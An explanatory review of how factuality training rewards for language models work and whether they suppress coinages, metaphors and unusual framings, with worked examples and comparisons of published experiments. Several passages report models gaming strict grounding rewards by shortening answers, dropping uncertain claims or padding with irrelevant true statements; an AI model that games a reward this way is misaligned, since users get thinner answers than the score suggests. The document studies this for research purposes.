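# Does factuality training suppress linguistic and conceptual novelty in language models?

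## What factuality training rewards and what counts as novelty

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text is fluent but contains some hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that are false or unsupported by the available evidence. Factuality training is further training that rewards accurate or supported statements, or penalizes false or unsupported ones.

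Factuality training may reduce novelty as a side effect. Newly coined words don't appear in reference works, most metaphors are false if taken literally, and an unusual framing of a subject has few precedents. A training signal that penalizes whatever lacks support could penalize these along with the errors, making a model duller as it becomes more accurate. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the training scores and how.

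### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models* (2026), *blue* and *clear* are likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and *refrigerator* is not. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It is zero for a token with a probability of 1 and rises as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal of the tokens in a text. It can be thought of as the average number of options the model chooses between at each step (*Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, 2020).

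Jurafsky and Martin give an example in a toy language with only three words, *red*, *blue* and *green*. The text is "red red red red blue". If a model gives each color a probability of 1/3, every word has a surprisal of about 1.10 and the perplexity is exactly 3. A different model gives *red* a probability of 0.8 and the other two colors 0.1 each, so each *red* has a surprisal of 0.22 and *blue* has 2.30. The average surprisal is 0.64, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 1.89. *Blue* is only one of the five words but accounts for about 72% of the total surprisal. A coined word in an otherwise plain sentence has roughly the same effect.

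A language model can build words that its training data never contained, and it always assigns them some probability, because its tokens can be word fragments or even single letters.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns such a model into something people can use.

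Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. To use SFT for factuality, a developer picks accurate examples. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten answers to each question and kept the one with the highest share of supported claims.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers, one of them marked as preferred. It minimizes

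loss = −log σ(β·log R₊ − β·log R₋)

where R₊ is the preferred answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, R₋ is the same ratio for the rejected answer, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Everything then depends on who or what marks the pairs. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the rejected answer to a question about malaria is "I don't know what malaria is", so preference data can punish abstention (declining to answer) as well as error. For factuality, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues paired answers with a large gap in accuracy but required their lengths to match within about 10%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, and without the length rule DPO teaches brevity.

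In reinforcement learning the model writes fresh answers as training proceeds, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and the update raises the probability of answers that score well. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, state the usual objective for a prompt x and an answer y:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to the reference model's. Solving for the maximum gives

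π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and this has a consequence for novelty. Take a plain answer and a striking one to the same prompt. If they earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, and their relative odds stay exactly where the reference model put them. On paper, then, a factuality reward turns a model against novel wording only where novel wording scores worse.

In practice, training stops short of this optimum, and habits rewarded on factual questions, such as short answers and safe generalities, can spread to prompts that don't ask for facts. This matters because the training prompts are mostly factual. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues generated fact-seeking questions for training, and Chen, Asai and colleagues kept only those real conversations whose responses contained verifiable content.

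### How an answer becomes a score

Most factuality rewards for long answers share a pipeline, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a version that later work uses widely.

1. Extract. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with a little surrounding context, and lists the verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state in the real world. It skips advice, fiction and opinion.
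2. Retrieve. Each claim becomes a Google Search query, which returns up to ten results.
3. Verify. A language model compares the claim with the results and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. Score. Precision P is the share of claims with support. Recall R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims that models make on that kind of task. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

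For example, if an answer makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and the target is sixteen supported claims, then P = 0.8, R = 0.5 and the score is about 0.62.

How factuality training affects novelty depends largely on which statements are extracted for checking. Two earlier tools, FActScore and SAFE, treat everything in a text as checkable. From a passage on plant pigments, SAFE extracted the simile that betacyanin is like a superhero cape and sent it for verification. Song and colleagues designed their extractor to skip such content. It found 0.03 claims per sentence in GPT-4's fiction, against 2.31 in its continuations of nonfiction books, so almost nothing in a requested story would be checked. Figurative language inside an explanation is harder to handle, and methods differ. The method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) rewrites a sentence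 that mixes verifiable and unverifiable content so that only the verifiable part remains. The judge in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) has a separate label for sentences that need no factual attribution, such as "Enjoy your fruit!"

The treatment of missing evidence matters at least as much. Song and colleagues had three annotators check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted only 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135, usually because they didn't mention some part of the claim. Since contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. Fifteen out of every sixteen unsupported claims in that sample were therefore inconclusive. Truly new claims will tend to be labeled unsupported too.

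Reward designers have made different choices here. With F supported claims out of T, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use

r = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

where the second and third terms exist because precision alone rewards saying one safe thing. An unsupported claim lowers the first term a little. *FARCA* (2026) puts a sign on each claim, by turning a support score h between 0 and 1 into 2h − 1, so a claim with no backing counts as a minus. The strictest design is a reward that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, test: an answer gets 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory, and otherwise 0. One stray sentence costs the whole reward.

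Chen, Asai and colleagues also give the whole answer a reward of 0 or 1, but an answer gets 0 only if it contradicts the retrieved documents. They do not penalize information that is merely absent from those documents. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this reward and the claim-counting one of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues as its two reinforcement-learning baselines. Both count as factuality training, but they treat an unattested word in opposite ways. Labels that separate unverifiable claims from non-factual ones help only if the score uses the distinction. The verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a method for filtering claims after generation, applies such labels but then counts both kinds of claim as unsupported.

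### Accuracy, calibration and low perplexity

Calibration, like accuracy, puts pressure on a model's wording. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the events occur or the statements are true. Calibration can apply to the truth of statements or to the choice of the next token, and the two have different implications for new words. Pressure toward calibrated statements tends to make a model hedge or abstain. The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues mixes pressure toward accuracy with pressure toward calibration, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so receives the full reward.

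Low perplexity is a third pressure, and it takes two forms. Pretraining lowers the perplexity of human-written text, which does not push out rare words, because human text contains them and a good predictor has to assign them roughly accurate probabilities. The other form favors low-perplexity output, and it directly penalizes unexpected words, whether true or false. It comes from sampling methods that keep only the most likely tokens and from human raters with a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text when quality is equal. The KL penalty does not fit either form well, because it keeps the model's output close to the reference model's, including how often odd words appear.

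### Novelty, appropriateness and diversity

A coinage is a newly formed word or fixed expression. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), which tests how models handle recent vocabulary, distinguishes lexical neologisms (new words for new things), morphological ones (new combinations of familiar word parts) and semantic ones (old words with new senses). Perplexity was highest for lexical neologisms, lower for morphological ones and lowest for semantic ones, so pressure toward low perplexity would affect the three types unequally.

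A metaphor describes one thing as another to bring out a likeness. An unusual framing presents a subject through a category or question that people seldom apply to it, such as treating a traffic jam as a pricing mistake. Framing differs from metaphor for a claim checker because every claim in an unusually framed passage may be true and well documented. The novelty can lie entirely in which facts the writer chose and what they are meant to explain.

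The standard definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, because novelty alone would admit nonsense such as a random string of letters. Value here means fitness for a purpose, and researchers who study text often call it appropriateness. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard definition through psychology and philosophy, and adds surprise as a further condition, following the philosopher Margaret Boden.

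For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers gave 8,618 ratings of expressions from human and machine fiction. An expression counted as creative only if the rater found it novel, sensible on its own and fitting in context. The study also used perplexity to measure how rare each expression's word sequences were in a training corpus of trillions of tokens. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that an expression was rated creative. Yet about 91% of the ratings in the rarest quarter were not "creative", and about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One of those was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words in an ordinary order. A fall in perplexity after training is therefore weak evidence of lost creativity, because much of what disappeared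 may not have been creative.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between originality and usefulness ratings for answers to the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Training that made answers more useful might therefore make them less original, even if the training had nothing to do with truth. An experiment that reports only one of these ratings can mislead in either direction.

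Novelty is how far one output departs from what already exists, while diversity is how much a set of outputs varies. If a model answers every request for a new rain word with the same original coinage, its answers are novel but not diverse. The reverse is true if it offers forty familiar synonyms. The Alternative Uses Task measures divergent creativity, the production of varied and original ideas. Convergent creativity, solving a problem correctly within its constraints, is a different skill, and a reward for accuracy might well improve it.

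### One coinage, one metaphor, one false claim

Suppose someone asks a model for a short essay on office email, and the answer includes these sentences:

- Coinage: "Sendspotting is noticing the typo in a message a second after it has gone."
- Metaphor: "The Send button is a pair of reading glasses."
- False attribution: "Samuel Johnson coined the word *sendspotting* in 1755."

Only the attribution is a hallucination. The pressures sort the sentences quite differently.

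| | Reward for supported claims | Penalty for contradictions only | Calibration of statements | Low-perplexity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinage | Penalty if the extractor lists the definition as a claim | No penalty | No penalty if well aimed | Penalty |
| Metaphor | Penalty if the judge takes it literally | Penalty if the judge takes it literally | No penalty if well aimed | Penalty if the wording is rare |
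| False attribution | Penalty | Penalty only if a document conflicts with it | Penalty if stated confidently | Little or none |

The sentence that coins the word is likely to be penalized because it is worded like a dictionary entry. The extraction prompt that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their claim-counting baseline lists names and definitions among the things to extract. The search finds no such word, so the sentence gets the same verdict as the lie about Johnson. "Call it sendspotting" might avoid this, since it proposes a usage instead of reporting one. A reward that penalizes only contradictions would penalize neither wording.

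That leniency can let false attributions through. The verifier's instructions in Chen, Asai and colleagues list wrong attributions as errors, but no document records who coined a word invented a minute ago. A verifier might still reject an attribution to 1755 by reasoning that there were no Send buttons then. If the same fabrication named a living linguist and a recent date, it could easily pass.

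The contradiction-only design protects the metaphor less. Its instructions count wrong classifications as errors, and many documents make clear that a Send button is not eyewear. Under either kind of reward, the sentence avoids a penalty only if the judge recognizes the metaphor.

Calibration should affect only the attribution, where the model should hedge or say "I don't know" when its confidence is low. The other sentences contain no fact for the model to be unsure of. Training would harm them if it scored confidence in their literal truth, or if the model became generally reluctant to use terms it could not vouch for.

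Selecting for low perplexity nearly reverses the ranking, because a filter on perplexity alone would be more likely to remove the coinage than the false attribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a surprisal of 2 nats. Its perplexity is 7.4. Replacing two of the tokens with *send* and *spotting*, at probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, raises the perplexity to 10.8. The false attribution is easier to predict because it repeats a word already in the context and otherwise follows the pattern of many true sentences about word origins.

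### The suppression hypothesis

The claim that factuality training makes models less creative must be more specific before it can be tested. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with a factuality reward and one with that component removed. They could then give both copies some prompts that permit or request made-up content and others that leave room for a fresh metaphor or framing. The suppression hypothesis predicts that the factuality-trained copy will produce fewer expressions that informed readers judge both novel and appropriate, even among answers of equal length where neither copy abstained.

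If the two copies differ too little for readers to care, or the factuality-trained copy does better, the hypothesis is false for that reward. If the gap vanishes once lengths match, the model has learned to say less, which is a real drawback but a different one from losing novelty. The same test works for calibration and low perplexity if training for either one replaces the factuality training, but a positive result for one of the three is not evidence about the others.

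Several seemingly relevant findings do not meet this standard. *CREATE* (2026), a benchmark in which models link concepts through chains of associations, reports that creative utility drops steadily as the required share of factual links rises. But this requirement filters finished outputs, so it can only remove answers and does not show what a model would write after training. The same benchmark gives GPT-5 lower creative utility and higher factuality than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the two models differ in far more than their factuality training. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) finds that training for creative association can reduce precision, which does not imply that training for precision reduces creative association.

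Wang and colleagues come closer, since they vary only the reward within each model family and include creative-writing prompts in their tests. On those prompts, they measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed competitor's, but the judge can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to novelty.

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. It argues from experiments on models' internal activity that creativity and hallucination rely on overlapping computations, and that the trade-off between creativity and factuality is "a structural feature of how these models are built". If so, changing the reward would not be enough to remove the trade-off from current models. An accuracy reward that reduced hallucinations without making novel, appropriate language less frequent would be direct evidence against this claim.

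## Reinforcement learning that rewards supported claims

The most direct evidence on whether a factuality reward harms creative writing comes from the experiment by Wang and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train five versions each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The five versions of each model had the same 4,000 prompts and settings but different rewards. Half of the prompts came with a document that the answer had to agree with, and the rest were open requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

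### Five rewards on the same prompts

The rewards draw on four measurements of an answer:

- G is 1 if a judge model finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and 0 otherwise.
- C is coverage. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each prompt. An answer gets 0.8 times the share of required points it covers, and up to 0.2 more for optional points once it has covered every required one.
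- F is the number of supported sentences.
- W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one that the starting model wrote earlier, and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions tell it not to focus on factuality.

The five rewards combine them like this:

- Grounding only: G
- Proxy: G + 0.1·log(1 + F) + 0.1·W
- Grounding and coverage: 0.5·G + 0.5·C
- Combined: 0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·W
- Coverage only: C

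The proxy reward adapts the claim-counting reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, with the strict G in place of the share of supported claims.

After training, Wang and colleagues measured grounding, coverage and the number of factual sentences on four factual benchmarks. They also ran CL-bench, which scores answers against task-specific checklists. They tested creative writing with prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, and had GPT-4.1 compare each answer with one from a fixed competitor. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, except those in the last column.

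| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate | Same, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Proxy | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 | 0.024 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 | 0.028 |
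| Combined | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 | 0.056 |

The grounding-only reward nearly doubled Qwen's grounding and roughly halved its creative-writing win rate. Arena-Hard has 250 creative-writing prompts, so if the researchers used them all, Qwen's wins fell from 52 to 27. This drop is larger than chance variation among prompts would normally produce, though the researchers report no repeat training runs. The combined reward raised the win rate to 0.292 and kept grounding above its starting level.

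The most relevant comparison for the suppression hypothesis is between the coverage-only and grounding-and-coverage rewards, which differ only in the factuality component. (The smaller weight on C makes no difference, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards for each prompt.) Adding the factuality component roughly halved the win rate on this test, from 0.376 to 0.180 for Qwen and from 0.056 to 0.028 for DeepSeek.

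The fall in Qwen's coverage under the grounding-only reward, from 0.459 to 0.334, is weaker evidence than it looks. About 70% of it comes from one benchmark, in which the model has to write biographies without any documents. Coverage on that benchmark collapsed under all five rewards, including the coverage-only reward. On the other three benchmarks together, the grounding-only reward lowered coverage only from 0.483 to 0.433.

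Some of the DeepSeek figures are inconsistent. According to the paper's text, the proxy reward lowered the creative-writing win rate from 0.031 to 0.008 and the CL-bench score from 0.064 to 0.017. The main results table instead gives drops from 0.046 to 0.024 for creative writing and from 0.064 to 0.025 for CL-bench. The table's labels for the grounding-only and proxy rewards are probably swapped, at least in part, which would explain some of the mismatch. Averaging the appendix's separate benchmark results gives a grounding of 0.496 for the grounding-only reward and 0.512 for the proxy reward, but the main table reverses these values, along with the two rewards' coverage and sentence counts. It also lists the text's CL-bench figure of 0.017 under grounding only. The same averaging gives the combined reward a grounding of 0.451, but the main table lists 0.382.

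Both rewards cut DeepSeek's win rate by about half or more on any version of the numbers, so the direction of the result holds. But a win rate of 0.046 is only 11 or 12 wins in 250, so the DeepSeek results add little precision. Qwen's grounding figures pass the same check against the appendix.

### Why saying less pays

Under an all-or-nothing reward, each extra factual sentence adds a risk of losing the reward without increasing it. If each sentence independently has a 92% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 factual sentences gets the reward 66% of the time, compared with 43% for 10 sentences and 19% for 20.

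These numbers are close to Qwen's on FACTS Grounding, where every prompt includes a document. Before training, Qwen's answers averaged 9.5 factual sentences, and about 44% of the answers were fully supported, which corresponds to a support rate of roughly 92% per sentence. After grounding-only training, the answers averaged 4.6 factual sentences, and 81% were fully supported. At that shorter length, about 67% would have been fully supported even if accuracy per sentence had not improved. On this rough estimate, shorter answers account for around three-fifths of the improvement.

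DeepSeek learned the shortcut faster, with its answers shrinking sharply within a few training steps in early grounding-only runs. Wang and colleagues responded by adding a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the same problem and two attempts to fix it. A bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did little to raise the number of claims. A reward based on how many claims an answer made compared with the original model's did make answers longer, but the tension between length and accuracy remained.

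Averaging can create a similar incentive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested a factuality reward equal to the average estimated truthfulness of an answer's claims. An extra claim lowers this reward only if it scores below the average, so the model can gain by dropping its least certain claims. On questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724 while recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. When a judge compared answers for factuality and comprehensiveness on two other benchmarks, the trained model beat the starting model only 36.8% and 15.3% of the time. Adding a checklist of facts to the reward raised those win rates to 94.6% and 65.5%, though precision rose less than with the average alone.

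In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods on one base model. An extreme case was FAITH, which learns from questions with short answers. When asked for a biography, the model trained with FAITH made 0.6 claims on average, and it had the highest precision of all the models compared.

If a model learns to drop its riskiest sentences, those with coined terms or strange comparisons could plausibly be among the first to go, since they are seldom the safest in an answer. None of these experiments looked at which sentences disappeared.

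### How the combined reward works

Suppose a prompt has four required points and two optional ones. A short answer covers two required points, which gives it a coverage of 0.4. Every sentence in it is supported, but it loses to the starting model's answer. A long answer covers all four required points and one optional point, which gives it a coverage of 0.9. It beats the starting model's answer but contains one unsupported sentence.

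The short answer scores higher under both rewards. Under the grounding-only reward, it gets 1 and the long answer gets 0. Under the combined reward, it gets 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 and the long answer gets 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46.

Leaving aside the penalties for bad formatting and very short answers, a fully grounded answer never scores below an ungrounded one. It gets at least 0.5 from G alone, while an ungrounded answer can get at most 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for preference. Wang and colleagues attribute the combined reward's success to its softness, since flawed answers still get some credit. That credit never lets an ungrounded answer outscore a fully grounded one, so it must help in some other way.

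The training algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in this case. It then makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. What matters is therefore how an answer compares with the others in its group. Here is a group of four, with the two answers above and two more:

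| Answer | Grounding-only reward | Push | Combined reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fully supported | 1 | +1.00 | 0.66 | +0.38 |
| Long, fully supported | 1 | +1.00 | 0.96 | +1.31 |
| Long, one unsupported sentence | 0 | −1.00 | 0.46 | −0.25 |
| Short, one unsupported sentence | 0 | −1.00 | 0.08 | −1.44 |

The grounding-only reward does not favor the full answer over the thin one. The combined reward pushes the model more than three times as hard toward the full answer as toward the thin one, and only slightly discourages the rich answer with one error.

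The difference is larger when no answer in the group is fully supported. The grounding-only reward then gives every answer 0, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. The combined reward still ranks the answers by coverage and preference, so training reinforces a rich answer despite a flaw. Such groups should be fairly common. If every answer had a 0.214 chance of being fully supported, Qwen's starting rate on the benchmarks, about 15% of groups of eight would contain no supported answer. The real share would be higher if some prompts are harder than others.

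Coverage doesn't explain the whole recovery in creative writing, though. The grounding-and-coverage reward also never ranks a flawed answer above a clean one, but its win rate was below the starting model's. The combined reward moves a tenth of the weight from coverage to W, and its win rate was 0.292, compared with 0.180 for grounding and coverage. W is a judge's preference between two answers, and the creative-writing test measures the same kind of preference, so some of the recovery may come from training on something close to the test.

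### What the win rate measures

The halved win rate means that GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's writing less often, but it doesn't measure how many new words, metaphors or framings the writing had. A judge with a typicality bias might even prefer the more familiar of two stories.

Shorter stories could account for part of the fall in win rate. The paper doesn't report story length, only the number of factual sentences in answers to the factual benchmarks. Among the Qwen models, the one with the fewest factual sentences had the lowest win rate and the one with the most had the highest. But the pattern doesn't hold in between, where the grounding-and-coverage model wrote more factual sentences per answer than the starting model (23.0 against 16.0) and still won less often. If story length follows the length of factual answers at all closely, length can't be the whole explanation.

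A second experiment on Qwen3-4B suggests a more general decline. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained the model on summarization and question answering. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it had no unsupported passage, and otherwise a penalty equal to the unsupported share of its text. The Arena-Hard creative-writing score fell from 16.95% to 9.74%, although the training included no creative prompts, so habits learned on factual tasks evidently spread to fiction. The score on Arena-Hard's general hard prompts fell even further in relative terms, from 11.16% to 5.29%. Shorter and more cautious answers could explain that drop, but a loss limited to inventiveness would not. The model's summaries quickly settled at a shorter length, though the paper shows lengths for no other task.

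They also trained a version on 3,000 creative prompts, rewarding only good writing. Its creative-writing score reached 43.35%, but its hallucination rate in summaries rose from 7.34% to 24.31%. Averaging the writing and hallucination rewards gave a creative-writing score of 28.83% and a hallucination rate of 3.73%. In their preferred version, an answer gets credit for its writing only if it has no unsupported passage. This version had a creative-writing score of 27.54% and a hallucination rate of 1.08%, both better than the starting model's.

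Yu and colleagues used an all-or-nothing gate, and the creative-writing score still rose by more than ten points. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that such gates are what damage creative writing. The score probably rose because the model practiced creative prompts and was rewarded for writing well. If so, a grounding reward does the most damage when nothing else in the training supports creative writing.

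Their positive results call for some caution, because each version comes from a single training run and the model that supplied the rewards also judged the hallucination rates. A more serious problem for the creative writing result is that this reward model learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard, the same benchmark used to measure the gain. This last problem doesn't affect the drop under the hallucination-only reward, which didn't include writing preferences.

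### Penalizing contradictions instead

The rewards differ a great deal in how much they penalize one odd sentence. Suppose an answer has nine supported claims and also defines the invented word *sendspotting*, and the checker treats the definition as an unsupported factual claim. The answer loses the full 1 point under the grounding-only reward and 0.5 under the combined reward. In the claim-counting reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the precision term drops from 9/10 to 9/11, a loss of about 0.08, which still matters if the competing answers are otherwise alike. The contradiction-only reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues does not penalize the definition.

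Lack of support also doesn't reliably show that a claim is false. Amatya and colleagues labeled 300 claims by hand and compared their labels with those of VeriScore, the pipeline behind the claim-counting reward. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore's labels were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their contradiction-only reward with a version of the claim-counting reward on Qwen3-8B. In long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the contradiction-only reward and to 40.6% with claim counting. On short questions, where the model could say "I don't know", wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% with the contradiction-only reward and to 42.3% with claim counting.

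The two rewards differed more in their side effects. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers to general instructions, with a correction for length. The contradiction-only reward lowered the score from 54.7 to 53.9, a relative drop of 1.4%, while the claim-counting reward lowered it to 42.2, a drop of 22.8%. The gap was much narrower on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the contradiction-only reward raised the score from 41.7 to 43.0 and the claim-counting reward lowered it to 38.4.

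The contradiction-only model also wrote less, but with little loss of correct claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Its AlpacaEval win rate without the length correction stayed at about 59% even though its answers were shorter. Shortening answers therefore does not necessarily make a judge like them less, which is another reason not to attribute the creative-writing results entirely to length.

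This reward can still encourage short answers, because a model can avoid contradictions by saying very little. With a weak KL penalty, the model's answers became short and uninformative, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

A further test by Chen, Asai and colleagues suggests that the switch from support to non-contradiction doesn't fully explain the better AlpacaEval result. When they rewarded the percentage of claims that the documents did not contradict, AlpacaEval still fell, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. Turning the claim-counting score into a pass or fail also hurt quality. Only the reward that checked the whole answer for contradictions and gave it a single 0 or 1 avoided the decline.

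The training procedure also explains part of the preserved quality. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their ten benchmarks of general ability. They then used the same benchmarks to measure side effects, so a large loss was less likely to appear in the results. The claim-counting model still ended well beyond the 10% limit, even though its training stopped at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000.

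Published claims that factuality training is harmless can also fail to replicate. FLAME, which trains differently on factual and non-factual requests, reportedly did not reduce helpfulness, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 51.2% against ordinary training. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it, they got 37.7%, though they had to use different reward models and a different judge. No comparable replication exists for the contradiction-only reward.

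The choice of training prompts may help explain why Chen, Asai and colleagues found so little damage and Wang and colleagues so much. Both used WildChat, but Chen, Asai and colleagues kept only conversations with verifiable factual content, while Wang and colleagues describe no such filter. Some of Wang and colleagues' open prompts may have been requests for stories, and the grounding reward would have scored those stories. Their judge could exempt sentences that need no factual support, but it was also instructed to be strict. Prompt choice can't be the only cause of such damage, since Yu and colleagues saw a similar fall after training on factual tasks alone.

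It is also unclear whether the contradiction-only reward would have passed the same test. Chen, Asai and colleagues used ten benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, none of which measures novelty. The Arena-Hard score fell from 18.7 to 17.9, but they report no separate result for its creative-writing prompts. They therefore provide no figure comparable to the fall from 0.208 to 0.108.

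## Verification, layer contrast and retrieval without retraining

Developers can also reduce hallucinations without further training by having a model check its own draft, changing how it picks each token, or giving it documents to read. These methods don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so their effects last only while they are in use. They therefore can't reproduce the kind of training side effect that Yu and colleagues found, in which a reward on factual tasks can change how a model writes fiction. This limits what they can show about factuality training, but they allow a cleaner comparison because the same model writes with and without the method.

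Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for three methods in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* Self-checking appeared to raise creativity, contrasting the model's layers appeared to lower it slightly, and retrieving documents had little effect. They had expected all three methods to reduce it.

### How the methods work

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a self-checking method with four steps:

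1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York City includes Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list omits her. The method works because models handle short questions better than long answers. Only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. In the best version for biographies, the model answers each question without seeing the draft, then explicitly compares its answers with the draft. This raised the factuality score from 55.9 to 71.4 but cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification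 and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that self-checking without outside information may confirm a mistake.

Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes the choice of each token. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes next-token probabilities. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, convert the output of earlier layers too. For each token, the procedure is:

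1. Compute probabilities from the final layer and from several candidate earlier layers.
2. Pick the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's.
3. Exclude every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token x as log(q_final(x)/q_early(x)), and turn the scores back into probabilities.

DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge tends to enter in the later layers. For the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is plausible throughout, while "Olympia" gains probability late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final layer gives Seattle 0.40 and Olympia 0.35, and the early layer gives them 0.40 and 0.05. Dividing the final probabilities by the early ones gives 1 for Seattle and 7 for Olympia. If no other token passes the cutoff, Olympia's probability becomes 7/8. On TruthfulQA, a test built around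 common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points across four LLaMA models.

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection for passages related to the prompt and adds them to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues added the three best matches from a collection of coding tutorials, documentation, code repositories and programming solutions.

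### Two measures of divergent creativity

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeoCoder, a benchmark of 199 easy programming problems. Each problem has up to five constraints that ban techniques such as for loops. A program's divergent score is the share of its techniques that appear in none of 30 human solutions to the same problem. If a program uses three techniques and only recursion is new, it scores 1/3, whether or not it works. The convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test and obey the bans.

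CS4, from Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *CS4*, asks a model to revise a story by GPT-4 so that it meets between 7 and 39 constraints. Banerjee and colleagues used its diversity score as their measure of divergent creativity:

diversity = (distinct 2-grams / all 2-grams) × (distinct 3-grams / all 3-grams) × (distinct 4-grams / all 4-grams)

An n-gram is a run of n words. For convergent creativity they used the story's coherence multiplied by the share of constraints it met.

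The table gives the approximate change in divergent creativity for each method, as a percentage of the unmodified model's score. Ranges span results for different numbers of constraints, and each result averages three runs. Retrieval was tested only on NeoCoder, since story writing has no obvious collection to search.

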